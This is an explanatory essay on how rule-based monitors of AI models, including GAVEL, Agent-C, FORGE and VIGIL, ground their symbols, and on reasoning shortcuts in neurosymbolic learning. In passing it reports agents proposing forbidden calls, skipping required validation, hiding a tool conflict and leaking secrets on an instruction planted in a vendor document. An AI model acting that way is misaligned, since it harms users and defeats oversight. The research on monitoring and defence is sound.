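A person or a language model names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for a common theme. The name can be wrong because these texts may be unusual. If the top twenty are all threatening letters from a tax office, the feature could represent threats, taxes or official letters. Texts that activate it more weakly might show which.

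Features also split as dictionaries get larger. A small dictionary may contain one feature for threats, while a larger one has separate features for legal, financial and physical threats. A rule that refers to threats then has to join all of these features with "or", and it will miss any that its author overlooked.

The penalty can also make a feature miss cases that its name should cover. Suppose a dictionary has a "threat" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "tax" feature with direction (0, 1). A threat about unpaid taxes has the activation (3, 4), so the autoencoder represents it with "threat" at strength 3 and "tax" at strength 4, for a total strength of 7. Now add a feature for tax threats, with direction (0.6, 0.8). At strength 5, this feature reproduces the activation exactly on its own, and the penalty is smaller because 5 is less than 7. The "threat" feature then drops to zero even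 though the text contains a threat. A rule that uses only the "threat" feature would work for most threats but miss those about taxes, and the feature's name would not indicate this exception.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe such coverage gaps as unpredictable, but they found sparse autoencoder features useful for checking other evidence. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, which supported the explanation that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. Rozenfeld and colleagues object to using sparse autoencoders for rules because they are expensive to train and may never find the concept a policy needs.

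A complete dictionary of a model's concepts would remove that objection, but building one is no longer the main goal of the leading research teams. Anthropic's team long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components, but according to Lindsey, it has moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

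### GAVEL and its cognitive elements

Rozenfeld and colleagues combine a trained detector with logical rules. They took the idea from computer security, where organisations share rules for recognising attacks through tools such as Snort and YARA. Their system, GAVEL, has a vocabulary of 23 *cognitive elements*. Seven are instructions to the user, such as "click" or "send", and three are tasks, such as "create content". Six are behaviours, such as "threaten" or "masquerade as human", and seven are topics, such as taxation. The detector learns them as follows:

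1. For each element, GPT-4.1 writes about 300 short examples. One for "threaten" might be "You will regret this unless you pay me."
2. The model that GAVEL will monitor receives each example with an instruction to think about the element while revising the text. The researchers record its activations as it writes the revision.
3. A small neural network learns to output a probability for each of the 23 elements from the activations of five tokens at a time.
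4. In use, an element counts as present once its probability has passed a threshold anywhere in the conversation. A program then checks the rules against the list of elements present.

Recording the model while it followed the instruction in the second step gave better accuracy than recording it while it simply processed the examples. The instruction also affects what the detectors' names mean. The detector for "threaten" learns from a model revising a threatening sentence on request, which isn't the same as a model threatening someone. Whether the first is a good substitute for the second has to be tested.

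Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a second part, which processes each token separately. GAVEL uses the attention outputs of the middle and later layers. It detected 95.5% of violations on average with these outputs, compared with 82.3% with activations from the second part. For racist content, the rates were 100% and 31%.

The rules use "and", "or" and "not". The phishing rule is

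`create_content ∧ (click ∨ provide ∨ personal_information)`

GAVEL also has a readable syntax that a program converts into such formulas. In the published example, the readable version of this rule contains "grant" where the formula contains "provide", a different element. The slip is small, but it is in the part of the system that people are supposed to be able to check by eye.

The elements are broad, so a few harmless conversations satisfy the rules as well:

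| Misuse | Rule | A harmless conversation that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | see above | The model writes a newsletter with a link for readers to click |
| SQL injection, an attack on databases | writes a database query, and a malformed or illogical query is present | The model repairs a student's broken query |
| Election propaganda | creates content, and the topic is electoral politics | The model writes a school report on how officials count votes |
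| Tax scam | threatens, and the topic is taxation | The model drafts a warning about penalties for late tax returns |

Perfect detectors would not help in these cases, because the rule is broader than the misuse it is meant to catch. The formula also doesn't specify how the elements are related. If a model writes a poem in its second reply and tells the user to click "Save" in its tenth, both parts of the phishing rule are true. Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest that shorter windows might capture context better than a whole conversation.

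When a rule fires, GAVEL shows which elements triggered it and at which tokens. A reviewer who sees "poem" and "Save" can dismiss the alarm in seconds. The examples are plain text, so other developers can reuse them with their own models. The same examples and rules worked with four open models. Detection remained high in Spanish and Mandarin, although the examples were in English. The detector added about 0.2 milliseconds to the 32 milliseconds the model needed for each token.

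### How well GAVEL works

The main test covered nine kinds of misuse, each with 100 violating dialogues and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group in the case of racism. When a rule requires several elements, GAVEL scores a dialogue by the geometric mean of their probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3. GAVEL had an AUC of 0.98 or more for all nine kinds. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless dialogue, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the chosen thresholds, GAVEL flagged between 0% and 2% of the harmless dialogues, while the classifier trained on whole dialogues flagged 7% on average. This supports the idea that small concepts joined by logic can be more precise than one broad concept.

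GPT-4.1 wrote both these dialogues and the examples used to train the detector, so the two may share phrasing that real users and scammers don't use. The monitored model was therefore processing another model's text and was not itself misbehaving.

GAVEL's results on outside collections are more mixed. It detected 76% of phishing requests, using elements and rules that a language model had generated automatically. It did better on political content (97%) and hateful content (91% and 98%). The false-alarm rates also vary within the paper. They are 14% for online-shopping scams and 9% for racism in the comparison of attention outputs with other activations, but almost zero in the main results.

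For everyday use, the most important figure is the rate of false alarms on ordinary conversations that have nothing to do with the nine categories. GAVEL flagged 0.8% of the dialogues in DialogueSum but 8.8% of those in UltraChat. The classifier trained on whole dialogues flagged only 3% of the UltraChat conversations, so GAVEL's advantage on related subjects didn't extend to them. In UltraChat, an assistant often writes things for the user, so "create content" is probably true in many of the conversations. Any later mention of clicking or providing something would then be enough to trigger a flag.

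It is also unclear how much the activations add when the misuse is obvious from the text. Given the definitions behind the rules and only the text of the dialogues, GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL. The activations helped more in a subtler test, where a model worked advertising for itself into medical advice. GPT-4 detected 24% of these cases, compared with 73% for GAVEL.

### How detector errors combine

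Logic combines true and false statements exactly, and it combines the detectors' errors too. Take a rule that requires two elements, each with a detector that finds 95% of real cases. If the detectors miss cases independently, both succeed in

`0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025`

or about 90% of violations. With three elements, the figure falls to 86%. Detectors that tend to miss the same conversations do better, because their misses overlap, but for two detectors the result always lies between 90% and 95%.

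Joining two detectors with "and" also reduces false alarms. If each detector wrongly reports its element in 5% of harmless conversations, independently of the other, both do so in only 0.25%. This figure depends much more on independence, because it stays at 5% if the two detectors make the same mistakes.

"Or" has the opposite effect. GAVEL's rule for romance scams contains a group of eight elements, any one of which is enough. If each detector has a false-alarm rate of 2%, at least one of the eight gives a false alarm in

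`1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15`

or 15% of harmless conversations. The rule avoids many of these alarms by also requiring emotional engagement and an attempt to build trust or pass as human.

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still make most alarms false when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations contain a violation, and the monitor finds 95% of violations and flags 8.8% of everything else:

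- Real violations flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless conversations flagged: 9,990 × 0.088 ≈ 879

About 1% of the flags are real. If GAVEL refused to continue after each flag, it would interrupt more than 90 innocent users for every violation it stopped. At DialogueSum's false-alarm rate of 0.8%, about 11% of the flags would be real. For half of them to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.1%. A test with 500 harmless dialogues is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about six false flags for every real one.

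None of GAVEL's nine rules uses "not", but rules with exceptions need it. A company might want to stop hate speech unless the model is quoting it for analysis:

`stop if hate_speech ∧ ¬quotation`

If the detector misses a quotation, `quotation` is false, so `¬quotation` is true and the program stops a legitimate conversation. If the detector reports a quotation where there is none, hate speech gets through. Negation therefore reverses the effects of the two kinds of error. Tuning the detector to report `quotation` at the slightest sign would be cautious in a rule that blocks quotations, but here it would let more hate speech through.

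The program can also stop the model too early, for example after it quotes a slur but before it explains the source in the next sentence. Rules without "not" avoid this problem in GAVEL when the window covers the whole conversation, because new tokens can only add elements to the list, so a rule that has become true stays true.

Every monitor of this kind also contains an implicit "not", because the model continues if no rule fires. The monitor therefore treats a missed threat as no threat, just as the car treated the road as empty when it missed the woman in the dark coat. These calculations assume that the error rates stay the same in use, but they may change if, for instance, developers train the model against its own detector.

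### Translating activations into text

The newest tools don't need a fixed vocabulary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' *natural language autoencoder*, the tool from the rhyme experiment, uses two modified copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation into a paragraph of text and the other to turn that paragraph back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activation, and the trained versions reproduce 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

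Nothing in this objective directly rewards true statements. The researchers found that the paragraphs make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and that more training doesn't reduce it. For a text about Korean historical records, one paragraph named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than details, and when they recur over several tokens. Anyone can check these claims against the input text, but that doesn't work for claims about what the model believes or intends.

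To use the paragraphs in a rule, a program has to turn them back into symbols. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for "the model recognises that it is being tested". They translated the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript into paragraphs, and a language model judged whether each paragraph expressed this recognition. They marked a transcript if at least one judgement was positive. This is a logical "or" over 50 judgements, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token would cause about 5% of transcripts to be marked by mistake if the errors were independent.

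The method marked 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the symbol had probably responded to the topic of testing rather than to a belief about being tested. Two of the researchers checked 186 of the judgements by hand and agreed with 97% of them. That is a good result for the last step, from paragraph to symbol, but it doesn't measure whether the paragraphs describe the activations correctly.

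Errors matter less when a person uses the paragraphs as leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The paragraphs suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Lindsey's December 2026 update describes translating activations into text as tractable. It reports that monitors based on such tools already run in Anthropic's products but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

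## Fifth view: rules should mention only what software can check directly

The monitors in the last section made many of their errors while turning activations into symbols. Advocates of the fifth view would skip that step. They write rules only in terms that ordinary software can read exactly, such as the name of a command, the number in a field or the order of two events. They accept that this leaves many things people care about without a rule.

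Language-model agents suit this approach. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that look up an order, send an email or issue a refund. The model acts by writing a tool call such as `refund(order=W7764382)`. A program has to parse that text before anything happens, so it can check whether the model has requested a refund without a trained detector. Software can also read a car's brake command directly, but it needs a trained detector to evaluate `pedestrian`.

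### A refund rule and the calls it blocks

Suppose a shop's rule is that its agent gives no refund before it has verified the customer's identity. In temporal logic:

`(¬refund U verified) ∨ G ¬refund`

Either there is no refund until a verification, or there is never a refund. The second half is needed because U requires the verification to happen eventually, and some conversations need neither a refund nor a verification.

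The formula has a gap, which shows up in a test case from Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. A customer identifies herself as Sophia Hernandez and asks to return a laptop from an order that belongs to Ethan Thomas. Once the agent has found her account, `verified` is true, and the formula allows a refund on anybody's order. A better rule connects the two calls:

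`for every refund(o) at time t, there is a find_user call at some t′ < t whose output is owner(o)`

The owner comes from the shop's database. With shortened tool names, a run might go like this:

| Step | Call the model proposes | What the program finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `refund(W7764382)` | No earlier `find_user` call | Blocked |
| 2 | `find_user(Sophia's email)` | No condition applies | Runs, returns `sophia_hernandez_2054` |
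| 3 | `refund(W7764382)` | The owner is `ethan_thomas_1791` | Blocked |

With an earlier rule system, AgentSpec, the agent in this test verified Hernandez and then requested the details of Thomas's order.

The symbol `verified` still has a grounding. Under the shop's policy, a customer counts as verified if an email address, or a name and postcode, matches an account, so anyone who knows Hernandez's email address can pass. The program reads the result of the lookup exactly, but the lookup is weak evidence of who is typing. A manager can see this weakness by reading the policy, and can fix it by sending a code to the customer's phone.

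### Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues enforce such rules with a system called Agent-C. Developers write them in a small language with forms such as `Before` and `After`, and a program translates them into first-order logic, which has signs for "for all" and "there exists". Each tool call then goes through these steps:

1. The language model writes the tool's name and arguments.
2. The program looks up the database facts that the rules mention, such as the order's owner.
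3. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls and passes the record and the rules to a solver.
4. If the record can still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule, the call runs.
5. If not, the program discards the call and has the model write another.

Step 4 refers to continuations because some rules concern the future. If an agent must close every file it opens, opening one doesn't break the rule, since the agent can still close it later. If any duties are unfinished at the end, the program marks the run as an error. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules.

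With open-weight models, the program can back up to the tool's name and make the same violation less likely on the next attempt. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so the program has to prompt their models again from the start. Qwen3-8B, a small model, completed 42% of retail tasks with backing up and 37% with prompting again, which used far more tokens. After repeated failures, the model receives an error message listing possible reasons and can change its plan, for example by looking up the customer first.

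The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. With Agent-C, every model complied with the policy in 100% of runs. The table shows compliance without Agent-C and how task success changed.

| Model and domain | Obeyed the policy without Agent-C | Task success without | Task success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
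| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The theorem predicts the 100%, so that result mainly confirms that the program works as designed. Part of the gain in task success may come from the scoring, because a run counts as successful only if the agent also obeyed the policy. Still, enforcement didn't lower task success for any of these models, though it made Qwen3-32B about 44% slower.

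The difference was larger when the simulated customer wanted something forbidden. In 17 such retail cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C obeyed the policy in 4 and completed the harmful request in 5. With Agent-C, it completed none of the harmful requests.

A formula can differ from the policy it translates even when software can check every symbol in it. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an *existing* gift card. The published formula accepts the original method or any payment name that contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but on its own it would accept a gift card that doesn't exist.

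### What FORGE and VIGIL can express

Agent-C's rules concern which calls came earlier and what they contained. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, whose rules can also refer to what may have *influenced* a call. In their example, an agent reads a vendor's document with a hidden instruction to email internal data to an outsider, then opens a sensitive file, then tries to send an email. Each of these calls could be legitimate on its own. The rule is written in Datalog, a database query language:

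`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

One FORGE rule blocks an action that sends something outside the system if both untrusted text and sensitive data influenced it. Other rules pass the labels "untrusted" and "sensitive" from each event to every event that depends on it, across any number of steps and between agents. FORGE can't determine which text affected the model's choice, so it counts everything in the model's message history as an influence and errs towards blocking.

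The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts the monitor receives are accurate. The second condition includes grounding, because someone has to mark the right files as sensitive.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks rules taken from the written instructions that come with an agent's tools. In one recorded run, an agent processing dashcam video estimated the camera's own motion and used the estimate to pick out moving objects. The instructions required it to validate the estimate before using it, but it validated only the format of the final output. In simplified form, the rule is `prec(consume(x), validate(x))`, where the shared x means that validating some other file doesn't count. Agent-C can express this rule too. VIGIL's language adds deadlines ("within the next five events") and bans that last until the agent has resolved a problem,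 but unlike FORGE, it doesn't track influence through a chain of messages.

On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its solver is exact, so the errors presumably arise earlier, when a language model drafts the rules from the written instructions or when a program sorts raw commands into event types. VIGIL reports a clause as unsupported if it can't connect the clause to anything in the run. It also can't observe what happens inside a script the agent starts.

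### Whether simple checks raise task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used even simpler checks, four short functions that read a proposed call and the database, then allow or reject the call. They tested these on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, including cancellations that the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

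The checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with new random seeds found almost the same gain. When a check blocks a cancellation, the reservation stays intact, and the model receives the reason and can still finish the task properly. Success rose by 19 percentage points on the 26 tasks where a check blocked something. On the other 24, it rose by 5 points, which could be chance.

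Nearly all of the gain came from the check on whether a reservation could be cancelled, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was just as deterministic but was right only 5% of the time, and it made the same mistakes every time. The checks added little in the retail tasks, where the shop's own tools already reject forbidden changes.

For the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment, and the true gain could be close to zero. Palumbo and colleagues provide better evidence on newer models. They ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on τ²-bench, and the models still proposed forbidden calls in about 11% of airline runs and 10% of retail runs. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% on the airline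 tasks where FORGE blocked at least one call, and stayed at 84.8% on the rest.

These gains depend on the rule forbidding actions that would also harm the task. In customer service, a forbidden change usually ruins the outcome as well, so preventing it both enforces the rule and helps the task succeed. Reddy and colleagues' program lets the call go through if a check crashes, which shows that they were aiming at task success and not at a guarantee.

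### Where learned judgement returns

The same retail policy requires the customer's explicit agreement before the agent cancels or changes an order. No database field records whether the customer has agreed, so Agent-C's developers gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, and a rule that the agent must call it before either action.

The agent decides when to call this tool, after reading the customer's reply. Suppose the customer writes "OK, and what would that cost me?" and the model takes this for a yes. It calls `action_confirmed`, the cancellation goes ahead, and the run satisfies every formula. The proof establishes only that the model recorded consent, not that the customer gave it. This is the same gap as between `pedestrian_detected` and `pedestrian_world`, except that here the model being checked also supplies the evidence.

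FORGE's airline rules check the customer's own messages for the confirmation, which is harder for the agent to get wrong. But they accept a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, so a customer's agreement to one change can count as agreement to another.

"Do not reveal sensitive information" is harder still to check. Palumbo and colleagues set up a personal assistant that can read a man's private messages, and had his manager ask when he was free. The assistant's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and stress. A rule blocked it using the symbol `llm_check`, which calls a language model to decide whether the text gives reasons for being unavailable. The second draft listed only times. Palumbo and colleagues describe this check as "inherently probabilistic", and point out that a single missed mention of a doctor would be a breach of privacy. They report that ShieldAgent,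 a system that derives logical rules from policy documents, also uses a program to decide some symbols and a language model to decide others.

When a rule mixes conditions checked by software with conditions judged by a model, how much of the guarantee still holds depends on the rule's logical form. If a refund requires `verified ∧ agreed` and a model decides `agreed`, no refund can happen without a successful lookup, however poor the model is. If the rule is `verified ∨ manager_approved` and a model decides `manager_approved`, a single wrong judgement can let an unverified refund through. Designers can therefore add model-judged conditions safely as long as these only give further reasons to block.

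*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how well language models judge this kind of conversation, using 2,160 airline and retail conversations from τ²-bench. A model read each transcript and decided whether the agent had handled the request correctly. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, only 56.2% of the time.

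Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. In 11, they confirmed that the agent had changed the database when the policy allowed no change. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the version, and giving it the policy document didn't help. A stronger model passed 6. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

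A small program with no model caught all 11 by checking whether a change occurred when one was expected, and only then. The program had an advantage over the judges because it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether to expect a change, and a real shop has no answer key. The judges also had to assess entire conversations. A narrow question such as "did the customer say yes?" may be easier, but Im's results are a reason to test that before relying on it.

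### How much of a written policy is checkable

In the τ-bench retail policy, software can check most of the rules about what the agent does to an order but few of the rules about what it tells the customer. Of the policy's eight opening points, two describe what the agent may do, and three set limits that software can check from the tool calls: the agent must look up the customer first, serve one customer per conversation, and make one call at a time. Checking the other three requires understanding the conversation: the agent must get explicit agreement after listing the details, must not invent information or give subjective recommendations, and must hand the customer over to a person only if it can't handle the request itself. The later sections, on cancelling, changing and returning orders, mostly concern order status, payment methods and product types, which the database records.

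A checkable rule also has no effect until someone encodes it. Software can easily count tool calls, but Palumbo and colleagues left the limit of one call at a time out of their Datalog policies. In retail conversations, about a fifth of the turns with tool calls contained more than one call, whether or not FORGE was used.

A shop with a detailed policy and a database is a favourable case. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five general rules that could apply to almost any agent. Each rule requires prior approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. On recorded runs from two collections of attacks on agents, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% in STAC, but also 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless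 runs.

The recordings hardly ever contained an approval, so the condition "approved earlier" was almost always false, and a rule about unapproved payments applied to almost all payments. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rule flagged 79% of harmless runs. The logic could express the right condition, but the recordings lacked the facts needed to check it.

Even tool names need some interpretation. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keyword, and their keyword "ack", presumably meant to find acknowledgements, matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack until they corrected it. They say this kind of monitoring cannot check policies about the meaning of free text.

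### Proxies for what matters most

Critics of the fifth view can object that it protects the wrong things. People want an agent to be honest and to avoid harm, but no field in a tool call records whether it does either. An agent could follow all of the shop's encoded rules and still talk a confused customer out of a refund she is owed, and since no refund is issued, there is no call to check. Rules over tool calls don't try to define words such as "harm" formally, and whether that can be done is a separate dispute.

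The reply is that a rule can prevent a harm without defining it. It needs a checkable condition that is true in every case of the harm, even if it is also true in many harmless cases. FORGE's email rule is an example. Its premise is

`G(planted_leak → external_send ∧ tainted ∧ has_secret)`

where `planted_leak` means that a hidden instruction has caused the agent to leak secret data. If this premise is true and FORGE blocks every action that satisfies the right side, no such leak can happen.

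The premise, like `G(pedestrian_world → pedestrian_detected)`, is about the world and can be false. Someone may forget to mark a file as secret, or the agent may reveal the contents in its reply instead of an email. But an engineer can check the lists of files and tools for such gaps, whereas nobody can list all the ways a pedestrian can look. The best argument for the fifth view is that people can inspect its grounding premise, even though it still needs one.

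In a small test of this rule, an agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials when its only protection was an instruction not to leak data. With the rule, it leaked nothing in five trials and still sent every legitimate email.

The larger AgentDojo benchmark shows the drawback of blocking harmless cases. Palumbo and colleagues took an agent with a simple defence in its prompt and added FORGE with one of two policies. The stricter policy blocks every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The more detailed one also depends on whether the user asked for the action and where its destination came from.

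| | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt defence only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| With the detailed policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| With the stricter policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |

Some of the remaining attacks count as successful only because the agent attempted a call that FORGE then blocked. Excluding those, 0.2% of attacks succeeded under the detailed policy. These worked through the agent's final written reply, which no rule covered.

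A bank might accept losing a quarter of its agent's usefulness for this much protection, while a travel agency probably wouldn't. Some proxies reduce usefulness much less. For a coding assistant, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule that blocks publishing code until security scanners have passed every recent edit. A scanner can miss a flaw, but the assistant can't skip the scan or publish edits made after it.

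## Do rules and correct answers fix what the symbols mean?

The first view, unlike the other four, requires that a correct rule and enough correct answers leave a network only one way to use its symbols. The car's rule is a counterexample because it allows the reasoning shortcut in which `pedestrian` and `red_light` swap meanings. For a small rule, we can count the shortcuts by hand, and the count shows fairly precisely when a rule can teach concepts.

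### Counting the shortcuts in the driving rule

Each street scene can be written as a pair of digits. The first is 1 if there is a pedestrian, and the second is 1 if there is a red light, so (1,0) is a pedestrian without a red light. The network's two symbols form a pair of the same kind. Marconato and colleagues describe what a network has learned as a *mapping* from each true pair to the pair the network outputs. This is a simplification, because it treats all images with the same true pair alike. With four true pairs and four possible outputs for each, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings.

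Now suppose the network always answers correctly under the double-arrow rule, where the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

| True scene | Correct answer | Outputs that lead to this answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | go | (0,0) | 1 |
| (0,1) | stop | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3 |
| (1,0) | stop | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3 |
| (1,1) | stop | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3 |

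That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings. The intended mapping leaves every pair unchanged, and the other 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps the two symbols. Another outputs (0,1) for all three "stop" scenes, so `red_light` means "something to stop for" and `pedestrian` is never true.

More driving data would not help, because the table already contains every possible scene. Another million images would only repeat its rows.

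In general, if M combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of mappings that give perfect answers by M^M, so the number grows very quickly. If we add a symbol for green lights and let the car go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings give perfect answers. These counts are not probabilities, since training may favour some mappings over others, but correct answers alone do not favour the intended one.

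### Reusing the symbols in an ambulance

A network with a shortcut still drives correctly. If correct answers under this one rule are all that anyone wants, shortcuts do no harm, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge. Even the formal guarantee survives in a weak form. Under all 27 mappings,

`(pedestrian_world ∨ red_light_world) → (pedestrian_detected ∨ red_light_detected)`

is true, so a proof that the car stops whenever either symbol is true also applies to the street. But the premise about pedestrians alone, `pedestrian_world → pedestrian_detected`, can be false. A proof that uses one symbol without the other may then be valid and still be wrong about the world.

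Marconato and colleagues show the danger by reusing the detector in an autonomous ambulance. The ambulance follows the same rule in ordinary driving, but in an emergency it may cross red lights and has to stop only for pedestrians. Suppose that a switch in the cab signals emergencies to the program, and that the detector classifies pedestrians as red lights. If a pedestrian steps into the road during an emergency, the detector outputs (0,1), meaning no pedestrian and a red light. The ambulance then drives on, even though the new rule is correct and the program has followed it exactly.

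Of the 27 mappings, 15 would make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. Another eight are safe for pedestrians but make it stop at red lights that it should cross. Only four produce the right behaviour in every case.

Training on both rules from the start would have left exactly those four:

- The empty road has to become (0,0), as before.
- A red light without a pedestrian has to mean "stop" in ordinary driving and "go" in an emergency, and only (0,1) does both.
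- The two scenes with a pedestrian have to mean "stop" every time, so the first digit must be 1. The second digit is free, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 mappings.

All four are correct about `pedestrian`. They differ only in whether they also report a red light when a pedestrian is present, and neither rule depends on that.

This count assumes that the camera network doesn't receive the signal from the emergency switch. If it did, it could use its symbols one way in ordinary driving and another way in emergencies. There would then be 27 mappings for ordinary driving and 16 for emergencies, or 432 combinations, and the symbols would be as unreliable in ordinary driving as before.

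Rules about the order of events can have the same weakness. In a game that Marconato and colleagues describe, an agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door, and avoid lava throughout. It may collect the two objects in either order, so it can use each object's symbol for the other and still earn the full reward. The swap matters only when a later task requires the gem alone.

### Checking a set of rules in advance

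Since the count depends only on the rules and on which combinations occur in the data, engineers can in principle check for shortcuts before they train the network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies how difficult this check is. In its first example, a network has to assign the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of image, using each number once. One rule requires the numbers for the first and fourth kinds to add up to 3, and the other requires the same of the second and third.

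The intended answer is (0,1,2,3), but (0,2,1,3) and (3,1,2,0) also satisfy both rules. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid mappings in all, because the first and fourth images can take either 0 and 3 or 1 and 2, the other two images get the remaining pair, and each pair can appear in either order. Labeling the first two images is enough to identify the intended mapping. If the first image is labeled 0, the fourth must be 3 and only two mappings remain. The second image's label then determines which one is correct.

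A quick test for shortcuts is to swap two concepts and check whether all the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that if they do, there is a shortcut, but that the test misses some shortcuts. Suppose three images show numbers from 0 to 2, and each number must be one more than the number before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks the rules, but (0,1,2), (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) all satisfy them, because rotating the three numbers preserves their order.

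No known method can quickly check every rule set for shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Verifying a given shortcut is quick, but proving that none exists may, in the worst case, require a search that grows exponentially with the number of symbols. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them is NP-hard.

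Some tasks are much easier than the worst case. Takemura and colleagues ran a standard logic solver on eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite for reasoning shortcuts, and it took about half a second or less on each. It confirmed that two of the digit tasks have no shortcuts if the network has to use each concept exactly once. For a driving task with 21 symbols, it stopped counting at its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. Their repair program removed all the shortcuts in that task, but only by fixing the correct meaning of all 21 symbols, one at a time. Someone would have to supply those meanings, which amounts to labelling every concept. The researchers used only a handful of made-up scenes for the driving task, and a full dataset might leave fewer shortcuts.

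### Four causes

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave the general formula behind these counts. In slightly simplified notation, it is

`shortcuts = (number of mappings α with rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every scene g in the data) − 1`

The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the scenes in the data, the training objective and the mappings the network can learn. Changing any of these can remove shortcuts.

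The rule causes shortcuts by giving different scenes the same answer. If the driving log recorded "stop for a pedestrian", "stop for a light" and "stop for both" as separate answers, each row of the table would allow only one output, and the number of possible mappings would fall to one. But such a log would already contain the concept labels that supporters of the first view hope to avoid.

Missing combinations in the data cause a different kind of shortcut, which more data can remove. Suppose a network learns digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, rule this out. The first determines 5, and the other sums then determine 4, 3 and 2.

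How often each answer occurs also affects what a network learns from limited data. Suppose the correct answer is the larger of two digits. An answer of 0 is very informative because both digits must then be 0. But if the digits are random, only 1 pair in 100 has the answer 0, while 19 in 100 have the answer 9. Marconato and colleagues report that 9 is easier to learn than 0 under these conditions.

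The usual training objective rewards only correct answers. One addition is a second network that must reconstruct the image from both the symbols and information about style, such as handwriting. It can't do this if two different scenes produce the same symbols, so the requirement rules out every such mapping. For the driving rule, this leaves the six ways to rearrange the three "stop" pairs. One of them swaps pedestrians and red lights, which reconstruction can't detect because the swap preserves all the information.

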